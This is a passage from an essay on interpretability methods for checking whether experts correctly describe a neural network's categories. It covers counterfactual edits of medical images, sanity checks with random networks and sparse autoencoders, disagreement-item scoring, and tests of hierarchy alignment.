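When two properties nearly always occur together in natural pictures, an investigator can separate them by changing only one of them in a picture and running the model again. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues automated the search for such edits and asked a panel of experts to interpret them.

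The study covered classifiers for eight tasks. Three used photographs of the outside of the eye to predict cataracts, poorly controlled blood sugar and low haemoglobin. Three used photographs of the retina to predict smoking, high blood pressure and sex. The other two used chest X-rays to predict whether the image was abnormal and whether the patient identified as Black. Doctors can recognise a cataract in a photograph, but they aren't taught to judge blood sugar from one.

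For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to copy the original pictures. Each copy had to look like the original and get the same answer from the classifier, which encouraged the generator to preserve the details that the classifier uses. The generator had 5,952 internal settings. The team discarded 2,048 that tended to cause coarse, unrealistic changes, then moved each of the others up and down on 1,000 pictures. They kept the settings that often changed the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction, which left about ten per classifier. The experts then watched animations in which one setting changed at a time. Earlier generators had turned a picture of one class into a picture of another all at once, so a striking change could hide subtler ones.

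The team used the cataract task as a control because the experts knew what to expect, and the method found known signs such as spokes in the lens. Most of the classifiers also predicted age or sex, so the team could see whether an edit changed those predictions too. Thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict both low haemoglobin and that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex.

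The team also wanted classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four of the eight classifiers fell below 0.8, and two of those were close to 0.7. These low scores weaken any conclusion about the diseases, but they matter less for a study of the model's categories, because even an inaccurate classifier has categories.

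The panel included doctors, social scientists and machine-learning engineers. In one case, the doctors saw an edit that thickened the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, but did not know which way it moved the classifier's blood-sugar prediction. They expected a thicker ring to go with high blood sugar, because the ring is more common in older people, whose diabetes is likely to be worse controlled. But the edit made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar.

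Lang and colleagues later found a plausible reason. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. The doctors' medical knowledge had led them to the wrong prediction, and someone who knew the dataset helped correct it. If the doctors had known the direction from the start, they might have explained it straight away, and nobody would have learned that their first expectation was wrong.

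The panel's work contains three kinds of claim, each with different support. The first is that an edit changes the classifier's prediction, which was measured, at least for the generated pictures. The second is that the edit changes "eyeliner", which is how the viewers described what they saw. One could test this by photographing the same eyes with and without eyeliner and running the classifier on both pictures. The third is an explanation of why eyeliner should be associated with low haemoglobin. This is a hypothesis about patients and the dataset, and Lang and colleagues say their method can't establish causes. The hypothesis about make-up and sex could be wrong even if the classifier does respond to eyeliner.

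How the edits were chosen also limited what the panel could discover. There was no time to discuss every edit, so one expert in each field chose in advance which ones to discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. A category that medicine doesn't use could easily look implausible. Lang and colleagues also found edits that visibly changed the picture but that the experts couldn't clearly describe. The attributes the panel discussed therefore can't show what share of a classifier's categories match medical ones. Several members also read the doctors' notes before writing their own, so their agreement with the doctors was not independent.

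### How people interpret varied examples

A good sample usually contains varied examples, because they show which differences don't affect the model's response. If a network groups together people walking, standing and sitting on railway tracks, this suggests that it responds to their being on the tracks rather than to what they are doing. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people see this kind of generalisation as a strength in a model.

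Thirty-three people without railway expertise judged what they believed was an AI system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or safe. Müller had invented the system's decisions and assembled the explanations by hand. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a scene, the system's decision and five snippets from other pictures that supposedly showed what the system had recognised. They rated how well the system had done its job, from 0 to 100.

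| Snippets for a person walking on the tracks | Average rating across all scenes |
|---|---|
| Precise: people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action: people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation: people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation: people walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant: people in similar clothing | 31.9 |

Generalisations scored lower than precise matches and about the same as wrong actions, although Müller had expected them to do as well as precise matches and better than wrong actions. Participants were much more sensitive to people's position relative to the tracks than to their actions. They mentioned position in 94 percent of their descriptions of the generalisations and actions in 37 percent. When they commented on variety among the snippets, they mostly treated it as a fault.

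Müller didn't ask participants to tell a generalisation from a misrepresentation, so this doesn't show that they can't. They may have noticed the difference and considered it unimportant. The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. When the system called a scene dangerous and the snippets were precise, the average rating was 91 from participants who agreed and 41 from those who didn't. Train drivers might respond differently, since they pay attention to people's actions when judging danger.

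An expert may misinterpret variety among the examples. An ornithologist, for instance, might dismiss a mixed group of ducks, sparrows and gulls as a mistake without noticing that every bird is beside water. It's safer to ask the expert what all the examples share and what varies among them, and then to test the answer on new inputs. A rating of how good the group looks isn't a substitute for that test.

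### A selection rule

The following rule combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are starting points.

1. Before looking at any examples, choose at least two sources that differ in a way that might matter, such as two hospitals or slides with and without tumours. Set aside a random sample from each for later testing.
2. Show the expert 30 random members from each source. If a tenth of the members don't fit a description, a sample of this size has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one exception. For an internal component, also show examples from weak, medium and strong bands of activity.
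3. Show about as many near misses, clearly marked as outside the category. Choose half because the expert finds them similar to members, and half because the model does, for example because they belong to a neighbouring category.
4. Ask the expert to write down what the members share, what varies and what separates them from the near misses. Only then show the strongest examples and any machine-written explanation.
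5. For each property in the description, edit an input so that only that property changes, or find two inputs that differ in little else. Have the expert predict the model's response before running it.
6. Test the description on the samples set aside in step 1, along with inputs that the expert and the model sort differently. If it works for only one source, limit the claim to that source.

If the expert has time for only twenty pictures, ten random members of the category and ten near misses are a better choice than the twenty strongest examples. If an exception makes up a tenth of the category, ten random members will still miss it about 35 percent of the time, so the expert's description should remain provisional until someone has tested it on new pictures.

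## Scoring answers against the model and against the expert's own classification

Fidelity is the obvious score for an expert's predictions about a model, but projection alone can produce high fidelity. To separate knowledge of the model from projection, the investigator needs three records for each test item:

- M is how the model sorts the item.
- O is the expert's own classification, recorded before the expert sees any of the model's behaviour.
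- E is what the expert says the model does with it.

When the model and the expert's own classification sort an item the same way, a correct answer doesn't show whether the expert knows the model or is projecting their own categories onto it. The informative cases are *disagreement items*, which the two sort differently. On these, an expert who knows the model gives the model's answer, and one who projects gives the answer from their own classification.

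The same test works for a written description. The investigator gives the description to a second person who has seen none of the model's behaviour and asks them to sort the items by it. The result serves as E. If the wording is vague, the second person may use their own categories, so the investigator should also record that person's O.

### A constructed example

Suppose an ornithologist predicts whether a network will label each of 200 photographs "waterbird" or "landbird". The network's label agrees with the ornithologist's own classification on 160 of them, and the ornithologist's predictions are correct for all 160. On the other 40, the predictions match the network's label 8 times and the ornithologist's own classification 32 times.

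Fidelity is 168/200, or 84 percent, but this is weak evidence that the ornithologist understands the network well. Someone who ignored the network and always gave the ornithologist's own classification, O, would have scored 160/200, or 80 percent, so whatever the ornithologist knows about the network added four percentage points. On the 40 photographs where O differs from the network's classification, 80 percent of the ornithologist's answers were O.

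Forty photographs is a small sample. For 32 out of 40, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from 65 to 90 percent. The whole range is above half, so the ornithologist probably answers from their own categories more often than not on photographs like these.

The ornithologist probably does know something about the network. Only eight of the ornithologist's 200 answers departed from O, and the network departed from O on all eight of those photographs. If the eight departures had been random slips, the chance that all of them would land among the 40 disagreement items is about 1.4 in a million.

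The expert may also match the network by accident. Disagreement items are often odd or blurred pictures, which an expert may sort differently from one day to the next. An ornithologist who first took a blurred tern for a swallow might recognise it the second time, say "waterbird", and so match the network. The investigator can guard against this by collecting O twice before the expert sees any of the model's behaviour, and using only the items on which both answers agree.

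### Telling projection from noise

With only two labels, every wrong answer on a disagreement item matches O, so a careless expert can look like one who projects. Items on which M and O agree distinguish the two, because projection causes no errors there, while carelessness causes about as many as on other items.

A careless expert might know the network's rule but slip about one time in six. This expert gets 134 of the 160 agreement items and 34 of the 40 disagreement items right. Fidelity is again 84 percent, but the errors are unrelated to O. Better examples might help the ornithologist who projects, while the careless expert needs a shorter session or clearer pictures.

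Errors are more informative when there are more labels. With ten labels, an expert who picks a wrong label at random on a disagreement item will match O, their own classification, one time in nine. If 30 of 36 errors match O, random slips are a poor explanation. But real slips aren't uniform, since anyone might confuse a teal with a mallard, so it also helps to check whether an expert's errors match their own O more often than they match a colleague's.

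An expert who has heard that networks are strange might also overcorrect and predict the opposite of their own answer every time. They would be right on all 40 disagreement items and wrong on the other 160. The investigator should therefore mix both kinds of item and not tell the expert which is which.

A regression puts these patterns on one scale. Code one label as +1 and the other as −1, and fit

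E = a + b·M + c·O

The weight b measures how closely the expert's answers follow the model when O is held fixed, and c measures how closely they follow O when M is held fixed. The constant a reflects any general preference for one label. Let p be the share of agreement items the expert gets right, and q the corresponding share of disagreement items. If both labels are equally common within each group, then b = p + q − 1 and c = p − q.

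| | Projecting | Careless | Overcorrecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 160 agreement items | 160 | 134 | 0 |
| Right on 40 disagreement items | 8 | 34 | 40 |
| Fidelity | 84% | 84% | 20% |
| Weight on the model, b | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Weight on own classification, c | 0.80 | −0.01 | −1.00 |

Researchers often prefer logistic regression for binary answers, but it has no finite solution for the projecting expert, who always gives the shared answer when M and O agree. Linear regression and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights both avoid this problem.

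Psychologists use the same idea to study how people judge each other. West and Kenny (2011), in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment*, treat a judgement as subject to a pull towards the truth and a pull towards something else, and estimate both at once. For example, someone guessing how satisfied their partner is may be influenced by both the partner's satisfaction and their own. In the ornithologist's case, M corresponds to the truth and O to the source of bias, while the constant a resembles what West and Kenny call directional bias. Their model also explains how a judgement can be both biased and accurate. People who assume their partner feels as they do will often be right if partners usually feel much the same.

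A large weight on O can't separate projection from a reasoned belief that the network is usually right.

### What the expert would have said anyway

An expert can also get disagreement items right without having learned anything from the model. An ornithologist who has read that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds might predict "waterbird" for a sparrow beside a lake before seeing any of the model's outputs. Comparing the expert's later predictions with the blind baseline reveals this. Suppose the ornithologist's blind predictions matched O on all 40 disagreement items. Then the eight later matches with M are a gain from seeing the network's behaviour. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all eight would favour the network less than 1 percent of the time. If the blind predictions already included those eight matches, the test detected no learning from the network's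 outputs.

The comparison should use the disagreement items, because the gain looks smaller in the overall score. Going from 0 to 8 out of 40 is a rise of 20 percentage points on those items, but it raises fidelity on the full set only from 80 to 84 percent.

Yang and colleagues used a separate group of 41 participants who saw no heat maps as their blind baseline. Unlike questioning one expert repeatedly, this design rules out practice as an explanation, but few investigators can recruit 41 pathologists.

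### Groups from an untrained network

Experts are good at finding names for groups of pictures. An investigator can measure how much that skill contributes to the results by mixing in groups from a sham network, which has the same design but random weights, without telling the expert which groups are which. If the expert names 80 percent of the real groups and 75 percent of the sham ones, the names are little evidence that the real network learned anything.

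The control became well known through work on heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A heat map that explains what the classifier learned should change as a result. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, even when nothing the network had learned was left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

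With two further methods, a viewer could still make out the bird in the maps after several rounds of randomisation, even though the maps' signed values no longer correlated with the original ones. Someone judging by eye would therefore have approved maps from a largely random network.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a test picture, as a person would expect from a network that could recognise it.

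*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the control to sparse autoencoders, whose components experts increasingly have to name. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several versions of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 components from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each component from examples, then used the explanation to judge which words in new examples had been marked correctly.

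In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of every word, so the same word had different numbers each time it appeared. Explanations of those components did little better than chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because even a network with random weights responds to the word "station" fairly consistently, and the language model can describe that response.

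A measure of variety did separate the trained models from the random ones. Components in later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. So an investigator should compare the kinds of names an expert gives as well as the number. For example, a component could fit the name "the word 'station'" without any training, but probably not the name "passages about a delayed journey".

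Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder normally learns when each component is active and which direction in the activations it represents. They either fixed one of these at random values or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained the rest as usual. On an automated test of how well explanations fit the components, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of whether changing a component edits the model's answers as intended, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

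These restricted autoencoders were not entirely random, because half of each one was still trained. In the version with limited movement, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees. The close scores are therefore better evidence against the tests than against autoencoders in general. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

A sham group can still reflect a real similarity in how a network treats its inputs. A network with random weights might respond similarly to pictures with a lot of blue. An expert who calls these "blue pictures" and correctly predicts which new pictures will join the group has described it accurately. The control shows that training didn't create the category, which counts against the expert only if they claimed that the network had learned to recognise something, such as ducks.

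### Whether people recognise the names

In the autoencoder studies, language models wrote the explanations and graded them. One model can write a fluent name for a group that no person would recognise, and another may approve it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) checked for this with human raters in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They had built a library of 33,732 concepts by having a language model tag millions of texts, grouping similar tags, and having a language model name each group.

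For 100 of these concepts, nine people saw only a list of words unusually common in the matching texts. They named each list themselves and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55 percent were 4 or 5, and 17 percent were 1 or 2.

Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own. The machine's names averaged 3.98 and the human ones 3.50. Decoys scored lower, at 2.72 for the name of a concept with similar wording and 2.08 for the name of a neighbour in the library's hierarchy.

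So people can often recover a concept from such evidence, and they recognise the machine's name for it. The machine's lead over the human names is weaker evidence, because the machine worked from 50 to 100 tags per concept while the people had only the word lists. The concepts also came from tagged text, not from inside a trained network. A name people recognise may still misdescribe how a model sorts its inputs.

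The decoys are worth using in any session with an expert, because a name for someone else's category can still get a middling score. A rating of 3 out of 5 for "carcinoma" is hard to interpret until raters have also scored "inflamed tissue" and "normal epithelium" for the same tiles.

### Swapping the outputs of two models

Suppose an investigator has two networks that use the same labels but classify some photographs differently, such as a waterbird network trained in the standard way and one trained on balanced backgrounds. The expert studies the standard network's outputs and then predicts its answers to new photographs. The investigator scores those predictions against both networks. If the predictions match the second network just as well, the expert has learned only what the two networks have in common, which may be little more than ordinary bird classification.

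A stricter version changes what the experts see. Half the panel sees the standard network's outputs and half sees the other network's, and both halves hear only that the outputs come from "the network". The two halves should give different descriptions. If both write "ducks, gulls and other waterbirds", they are describing the birds rather than the network. The photographs have to include some that the two networks sort differently, because otherwise even a perfect observer would describe both networks the same way.

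Heat maps again provide a close precedent. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of randomisation tests depend on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map that correctly explains the network would look the same as one that merely outlines the object. The remedy was to use pictures with more than one object, and to train one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps then highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this version of the test.

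That result is a reason not to use a random network as the only control. A panel might easily tell a trained network from a random one but still fail to tell one trained network from another. Most practical questions require telling trained networks apart.

### Planting a category

None of these controls shows whether an expert would notice an unfamiliar category if the model had one. To find out, the investigator can train a network to have such a category and then question the expert as usual.

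*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a case that would suit this purpose. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to separate pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture. To plant this category, an investigator would train the network only on phone pictures of pets and professional pictures of wild animals.

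The investigator then has to check that the network learned the planted rule, because several rules may fit the training pictures, as they did in the stars and moons experiment. Testing the network on phone pictures of wild animals would show whether it did. The session should also include networks without a planted rule, and the investigator has to count false alarms as well as hits, because an expert who answers "it's the camera" for every network will find every planted camera rule.

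An expert may also miss a planted category because the method that prepared the groups had already missed it. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. They created 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 components.

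When some features were common and others rare, as in real data, all four kinds reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71 percent of its variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. When all features were equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9 percent, while another recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

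Real activations may not be built this way, so the percentages don't carry over to working models. Still, an expert who sees only an autoencoder's components can't report a category that isn't among them. If an expert misses a planted category, the investigator should first check whether it was in the material the expert received. Rare categories, which may also be the strangest, are the most likely to be absent.

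### Finding disagreement items

A good model and a good expert agree on most ordinary inputs. If they agree on 98 percent, an investigator who picks photographs at random needs about 2,000 to find 40 disagreement items, and the expert has to sort every photograph. On a random sample like this, even the projecting ornithologist would have a fidelity of 98.4 percent.

Golan and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared neural networks as models of human vision. Networks that do well on a standard test mostly agree with each other on its pictures, so people's answers to those pictures can't show which network is more like a person. They looked instead for *controversial stimuli*, pictures that two models confidently classify differently. In its simplest form, their score for a picture x is

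c(x) = min{ P_A(y₁ | x), P_B(y₂ | x) }

Here P_A(y₁ | x) is the probability that model A gives to one label, and P_B(y₂ | x) is the probability that model B gives to a different one. The score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only if both probabilities are high. If A gives "waterbird" 0.9 and B gives "landbird" 0.8, the score is 0.8, but it drops to 0.1 if B gives "landbird" only 0.1.

They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to increase a fuller version of this score. Nine models of handwritten digits made 36 pairs, and they chose 20 pictures for each pair. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in those 720 pictures and in 100 ordinary ones. No answer could agree with both models in a pair, so each clear answer counted against at least one of them.

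An expert can't classify a million photographs, so using this method with an expert requires an approximation of the expert's own classification. A small classifier trained on a few hundred of the expert's answers may be good enough. A program then scores a large collection of photographs, and the expert sorts only those with the highest scores. The expert's answers must replace the classifier's predictions for these photographs, because many of the high scores will come from classifier errors. If half of the high-scoring photographs are true disagreements, the expert sorts 80 photographs instead of 2,000.

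Real photographs are safer than synthetic ones for this purpose. When Golan and colleagues generated pictures to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, many of the results looked meaningless to people, and an expert can't give a useful O for a meaningless picture. If the collection contains too few disagreements, the next thing to try is edited photographs, such as one in which a gull has been moved from a beach to a car park.

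A set chosen this way over-represents disputes, so the investigator should report p and q separately and shouldn't quote the overall score on the set as fidelity. The investigator can estimate fidelity on ordinary inputs by weighting p by how often M and O agree in a random sample, and q by how often they disagree. In the constructed example that gives 0.8 × 100 percent + 0.2 × 20 percent, or 84 percent again.

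### What small samples cannot show

Ten disagreement items are too few for most purposes. If 8 of 10 answers match O, the Wilson interval runs from 49 to 94 percent, so the expert might be projecting nearly always or answering at random. If 128 of 160 match, the interval runs from 73 to 85 percent. Even an expert who matches M on all 10 disagreement items could have a true rate as low as 69 percent.

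Comparing experts takes even more items. Suppose one expert matches the model on 8 of 40 disagreement items and another on 14. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its margin of error is about 19 points, so the investigator can't say which of them knows the model better. The same problem arises when comparing one expert's scores before and after training if the two tests use different items.

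These intervals also assume that the items are independent. If all 40 disagreement items show land birds beside water, they test one fact about the network 40 times. An expert may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether they have noticed that fact. Neither result would be much evidence of how the expert would do on items that test other facts about the network, so it's better to have 10 items for each of four suspected differences than 40 for one.

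Extra experts don't solve this problem. Five experts who each answer the same 40 items give 200 answers, but an unusually easy picture is easy for all five. Madsen and colleagues' ratings had the same structure, with 205 sets of scores for only 34 concepts. They estimated that a machine's name outscored a human one 62 percent of the time, and they resampled whole clusters of ratings to get an interval of 58 to 66 percent. An investigator with a panel can likewise resample pictures and experts, but with only two or three experts, even this gives little idea of how the next expert would answer.

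## Checking the links of the hierarchy

An expert can name all of a model's categories correctly and still arrange them in the expert's own hierarchy rather than the model's. Suppose an ornithologist correctly identifies three groups inside a bird classifier as gulls, terns and ducks, then puts gulls and terns under one heading, because they are close relatives, and ducks under another. The network may instead group gulls with ducks, perhaps because both often sit on water while terns are usually in the air. Asking the ornithologist which pictures belong to each group would not reveal this difference, because the answers don't depend on how the groups are related.

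### What a link predicts

A hierarchy link means that every input the model puts in category A, it also puts in category B. The most direct test is to collect inputs from A and count how many the model also puts in B. This requires separate measurements of the two categories, such as the activations of two internal components or a model's answers to a yes-or-no question about each. If an investigator defines "duck" as the sum of a classifier's labels for mallard, teal and other species, every mallard is a duck by definition and the test can't fail.

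As with any implication, the investigator should decide beforehand how many exceptions are acceptable. The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of B. Finding 95 percent of A's inputs in B is good evidence for a link if B contains 20 percent of all inputs, but no evidence if B contains 95 percent. If nearly all of B is also in A, the two are almost the same category and neither is broader. For internal components, lowering B's threshold can make almost any link appear true, so the investigator should fix the threshold before the test.

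Kang and Lin built a hierarchy from a model's confusions, which are weaker evidence. Cars and lorries are easy to confuse even though neither category contains the other. Confusions can suggest that two categories belong together, but they can't show that the network has a broader category containing both.

The investigator can also change the broader category and measure the effect on the narrower one. If the network uses its "duck" component to recognise mallards, turning that component down should weaken its response to mallards. Turning down an unrelated component of similar strength is a useful control, because any large change might disturb the network. However, the network might instead compute "duck" from separate detectors for mallards and teal. Turning down "duck" would then leave the mallard detector unchanged, even though every mallard normally activates "duck". An expert's link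 could therefore be right about containment but wrong about causal dependence, or the reverse.

### One parent or several

In a tree, any two categories are either nested or separate. Describing a network with a tree assumes that the network's categories fit this pattern, which is easy to overlook because hierarchical clustering algorithms return a tree for any data, even random numbers. A network that responds to both plumage and background might group a picture of a gull over the sea with gulls in car parks, and also with boats at sea. A tree can keep only one of these links, and an ornithologist who has to choose one heading for the picture will probably choose "gulls".

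A concept lattice can keep both links because a category in it can have several parents. So the expert should list every heading a group might fall under, and the investigator should test each one. The headings can still be wrong, since two lattices of the same shape can contain different categories, as in the example of the five winged animals.

### Fitting a model's outputs to a human hierarchy

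In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with an entire human hierarchy at once. They represent the hierarchy as a graph that links narrower concepts to broader ones, and a concept can have several parents. They match each of the model's possible outputs to a concept, give that concept the output's probability, and add the probabilities up through the broader concepts. If a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "oak", 0.2 for "maple" and 0.2 for "willow", the concept "trees" gets 1.0. When two parents of a concept have the same parent themselves, simple addition counts the concept's probability twice there, so an investigator with such a graph should count each output only once at any concept.

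The method assumes that a model divides its probability between things it treats as similar. A model that has learned human categories should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles. The main measure, *abstraction match*, is based on entropy:

H = −Σ v log v

Here v is the probability of each concept at one level of the hierarchy. Entropy is zero when one concept has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Abstraction match is the average fall in entropy from a lower level to a higher one:

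M = average of [H(lower level) − H(higher level)]

Boggust and colleagues illustrate the idea with three photographs for which a classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20. The entropies below, in bits, assume that the classifier gave "shark" the 60 percent for the second photograph.

| Classes that share the probability | Groups in the human hierarchy | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups | Reduction |
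|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | trees | 1.37 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | fish; aquatic mammals | 1.37 | 0.97 | 29% |
| Three unrelated things | three different groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0% |

If someone redrew the hierarchy with a group for large ocean animals, the reduction for the second photograph would rise from 29 to 100 percent without any change in the classifier.

Two other measures compare particular parts of the graph. *Concept co-confusion* is high when a model often divides its probability fairly evenly between two concepts:

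C = Σ H(v₁, v₂) / Σ H(0.5, 0.5)

The sums run over all the inputs, and v₁ and v₂ are the two concepts' probabilities. A high score for concepts that are far apart in the human hierarchy suggests a similarity that the hierarchy doesn't capture. *Subgraph preference* is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one part of the graph exceeds the highest value in another.

The first case study used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which its makers arranged in 20 groups of five. The network classified 67.7 percent of the test photographs correctly. In nearly half of its decisions, its confidence was concentrated in a single class or group, but those decisions included only 18 percent of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, its confidence was spread over four or more separate concepts, and those decisions included half of its mistakes. So most of the mistakes crossed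 the boundaries of the human groups.

The group "people" fitted much better. Moving from "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" to "people" removed 74 percent of the network's entropy on photographs of people. This reduction needs a baseline, because merging classes cannot increase entropy. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 100 classes would show a 35 percent reduction with any 20 groups of five. Shuffling the classes between groups and recalculating the score from the same outputs would give a fairer baseline.

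Some of the poor fits may be due to the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two groups rather arbitrarily, because every group must have five classes. Its biological groups, such as medium-sized mammals, may also be hard to learn from 32-by-32-pixel images.

In the second case study, five older language models filled in a missing occupation, location or birthplace. Boggust and colleagues built the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which gave more than 1,500 occupation concepts on nine levels. Three specialists in testing language models examined the results. In one sentence, the correct answer was "composer" and the model predicted "photographer", but it assigned all its probability to kinds of artist. Other confusions, such as between lawyers and painters, were harder to explain. One specialist suspected that such confusions arose because the words occur together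 in the training data.

The researchers also measured whether the models preferred specific answers. When they compared one specific answer with one general answer, the larger BERT model preferred the specific one for 42 percent of the location sentences. This rose to 97 percent when they compared the best of all the more specific answers with the best of all the more general ones. But a larger set of words is more likely to include one with a high probability, so part of the change may reflect how many words WordNet lists on each side. The same problem affects a test in which the correct occupation, at any level of detail, beat every other occupation only about 1 percent of the time.

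The third case study examined a dataset instead of a model. Four healthcare professionals compared the disease codes in a collection of hospital records with the World Health Organization's hierarchy of diseases and found that the records didn't always follow it. Some of the mismatches pointed to known problems in the hierarchy itself, and the organisation has recently corrected some of these problems.

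Abstraction Alignment can show that a model fits a given human hierarchy badly, but it can't propose a better one. The classifier's confusion between sharks and whales was a useful clue, but a person still had to think of the category "large ocean animals". Because the method creates each broader concept by adding up narrower ones, it can't test whether the model has the broader concept.

### Building the structure from the network first

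Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, start from the network, recording how strongly each neuron in the last hidden layer responds to each picture and how strongly it is connected to each output class. They then use a threshold to replace each number with "high" or "low". Formal concept analysis derives a lattice from the resulting table of crosses. The lattice lists every containment in the table, including those nobody thought to ask about.

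Each step can lose information. Before applying a threshold, Hirth and Hanika placed pictures and classes in one space and assigned each picture to the nearest class. For 22 of 24 networks trained on ImageNet, this reproduced the network's answer for at least 93 percent of 100,000 pictures. After the threshold reduced each neuron's activity to "high" or "low", the match for one network fell from 99.9 percent to about zero, while the match for another was still 95.7 percent. Neurons in the networks that did worst never produce negative values, so a threshold at zero divides their activity poorly.

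The method worked better on networks trained to recognise 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer that could take positive or negative values. The simplified tables reproduced between 96 and 99.7 percent of the networks' answers. But the lattices contained between about 126,000 and 134,000 concepts, and roughly 3.5 to 3.8 million with 32 neurons. Leaving out the "low" entries reduced the 16-neuron lattices to between 5,200 and 6,573 concepts, still far too many for an expert to inspect. These totals depend on the threshold and the size of the layer, so they aren't a count of the network's natural categories, and neither is the number of components in an autoencoder.

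The lattice can also merge categories by accident. In one network's table, a type of cherry and a plum had identical entries, and in another's, two types of apple did. An investigator couldn't tell from the lattice alone whether the network treated the two fruits alike or the threshold had removed the difference. Running the original network on pictures of both fruits would help settle this.

The concepts in the lattice also have no names. Hirth and Hanika linked neurons to shapes, colours and biological classifications from Wikipedia, so their explanations depended on a human vocabulary again. Under one of their rules, a fruit was orange if three neurons all had low values, but the rule's confidence was only about 0.54. However, they added the vocabulary after the network had determined the lattice's structure, so a missing word could leave a concept unnamed but couldn't remove it.

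An investigator can combine the two approaches. The expert proposes links, and the investigator checks whether the lattice contains them. The investigator then selects some large concepts that match none of the expert's headings and shows the expert examples of them. This can reveal links outside the expert's tree without anyone having to read 100,000 concepts.

### Neurons shared by broader and narrower concepts

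In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, a version of *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for hierarchy links inside Pythia language models. For each concept, they used 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other concepts. They counted a neuron as tied to the concept if its activity separated the two sets well enough. They wrote their own list of ten domains with four narrower concepts each, such as "animal" with "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah".

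They found the neurons tied to all four narrower concepts and calculated what percentage of them were also tied to the broader one. For comparison, they paired each broader concept with four concepts chosen at random, or with the four concepts of a randomly chosen domain. The results for the largest model included these:

| Domain | Its own four concepts | Random concepts | A random domain |
|---|---|---|---|
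| Occupation | 32.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Animal | 42.5% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Colour | 54.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Vehicle | 73.6% | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| Sport | 75.8% | 9.2% | 12.7% |

The baselines show that the overlap isn't accidental. If anything, they are slightly too high, because random selection sometimes produced a correct pairing. But they don't distinguish a hierarchy from a shared topic. Sentences about dogs, cats and horses might also share many neurons with sentences about vets, even though "vet" isn't a category that contains dogs. A stricter baseline would replace "animal" with "vet" or "fur".

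Fedzechkina and colleagues found that two narrower concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", usually shared more neurons with each other than either did with the broader concept, "animal". So "cat" might score just as well as "animal" if it were placed above "dog", "horse" and "cheetah". They also didn't activate the shared neurons to see how the model's text changed, because the result would have depended on how many neurons they chose to activate. The study therefore shows that related concepts share neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the model places one concept inside another.

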